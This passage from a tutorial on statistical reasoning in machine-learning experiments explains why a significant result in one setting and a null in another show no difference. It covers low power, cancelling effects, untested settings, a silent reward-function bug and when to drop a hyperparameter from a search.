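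If a decision has a significant effect in one grid problem but not in another, that doesn't show that the effect differs between them. Suppose a decision saves 3 euros per hour in one problem and 1.5 euros in another, each with a standard error of 1.2 euros. The p-values are 0.01 and 0.21. But the difference between the two savings is 1.5 euros, with a standard error of √(1.2² + 1.2²) = 1.7 euros, so its p-value is 0.38. Tomek and colleagues cite a 2006 article by the statisticians Gelman and Stern about the mistake of inferring a difference from such results.

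The mistake is especially easy to make with low-powered tests. If a decision had the same effect in all five of Wolgast's problems, and each test had 35% power, the effect would be significant in some problems but not in others about 88% of the time. The apparent lack of benefit from Diff-Objective and Autoscaling in Load Shedding may therefore be due to chance. To show that a decision's effect depends on the problem, the experimenter has to test the difference between the effects.

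Opposite results, such as those for uniformly distributed data in Economic Dispatch and the Reactive Power Market, are better evidence that an effect differs between environments. Two significant effects in opposite directions with equal standard errors differ by at least 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value below 0.006. But choosing this pair from many makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

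Opposite signs alone don't show that a design decision helps one model and hurts another. Leaving out examples that lacked reasoning raised the score of one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's models by 6.9 points and lowered another's by 5.6. The second figure compares one run of each recipe. If that model's standard deviation across seeds is also 4.4 points, the standard error of the drop is 6.2 points, so a rerun could easily show a gain.

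### Other reasons for a null result

More seeds help only if noise is hiding the effect. A decision can also look unimportant because the experimenter tested too narrow a range of values. Patterson and colleagues note that it is hard to show an algorithm is insensitive to a setting, because this requires testing many values across a wide range, possibly in several environments. They recommend extending the range if the best result lies at the end of it. Wolgast chose some ranges, such as 0 to 2 for the reward bonus, from educated guesses and preliminary trials, so a null result for the bonus wouldn't show that a bonus of 5 has no effect.

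An effect may not be significant because opposite effects cancel out. Suppose a setting occurs in 70% of good configurations in one problem and 30% in another, and in half of the poor configurations in both. Pooling equal numbers from each problem then puts the setting in 50% of the good configurations and 50% of the poor ones. This may be why the share of uniformly distributed data had no significant effect across the five grid problems. The penalty weight's opposite effects on cost and broken limits can also cancel out in a score that adds the two.

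No matter how many configurations the experimenter tests, interactions can hide an effect within a single problem, as in the earlier example of line loads and the penalty weight.

A decision may be missing from the list of significant ones because it was never tested. Wolgast fixed episode length before the search, so it couldn't appear on the list, although its effect may have been the largest of all. Its absence therefore doesn't show that episode length is unimportant.

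The experiment may also fail to apply the intended change. While preparing their reinforcement-learning runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that one part of the reward, for following instructions about which language to reason in, could be zero because the program wasn't passing the instructions to the reward function. The program gave no error message, so the run would have looked like a fair test showing that this reward had no effect. They changed the program to check that the instructions arrive.

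A model can also receive rewards and learn little from them. In *Why2Speak*, about 15 of every 16 groups of eight responses taught the model nothing because all eight earned the same reward. In a longer run with more varied responses, this fell to about 3 in 16, but the model's decisions still didn't improve. This result makes insufficient training a less likely explanation for the lack of improvement in accuracy.

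### Dropping a non-significant decision

Wolgast suggests searching over only the most relevant decisions to save computing time. Leaving a decision out of a search means fixing it at one setting, which can be reasonable even without proof that it has no effect.

The case for leaving something out is strongest when the experiment rules out a benefit large enough to justify including it. Showing this takes only half of the equivalence test, because an experimenter who cares about only one direction can remove the bound on the other side (Lakens, 2017, *Equivalence Tests*). If the engineer would include voltage angles only for a saving of at least 2 euros, the decision depends on the upper end of the interval. This is 1.6 euros with 20 seeds, so leaving the angles out is sensible, but 3.4 euros with four seeds, so they might still be worth including.

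If two settings take the same resources to use, the engineer can choose the one with the better average. Suppose one setting is truly better by one standard deviation across seeds, and the engineer trains five agents with each. A t-test would find a significant difference only about 29% of the time, but the better setting would have the better average about 94% of the time. If the worse setting were the baseline, an engineer who switched only after a significant result would usually keep it.

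When computing time is short, it makes sense to start by dropping the decisions that showed no effect in a powerful test. A decision that was not significant across all five grid problems probably doesn't double a configuration's chance of being good, although it could have a smaller effect. A null result from one problem is a much weaker reason to drop a decision. The share of uniformly distributed data should stay in the search because its best value may depend on the grid. After the search, the engineer can retrain the chosen design with a few of the dropped decisions changed, using enough new seeds to detect a difference that would matter.
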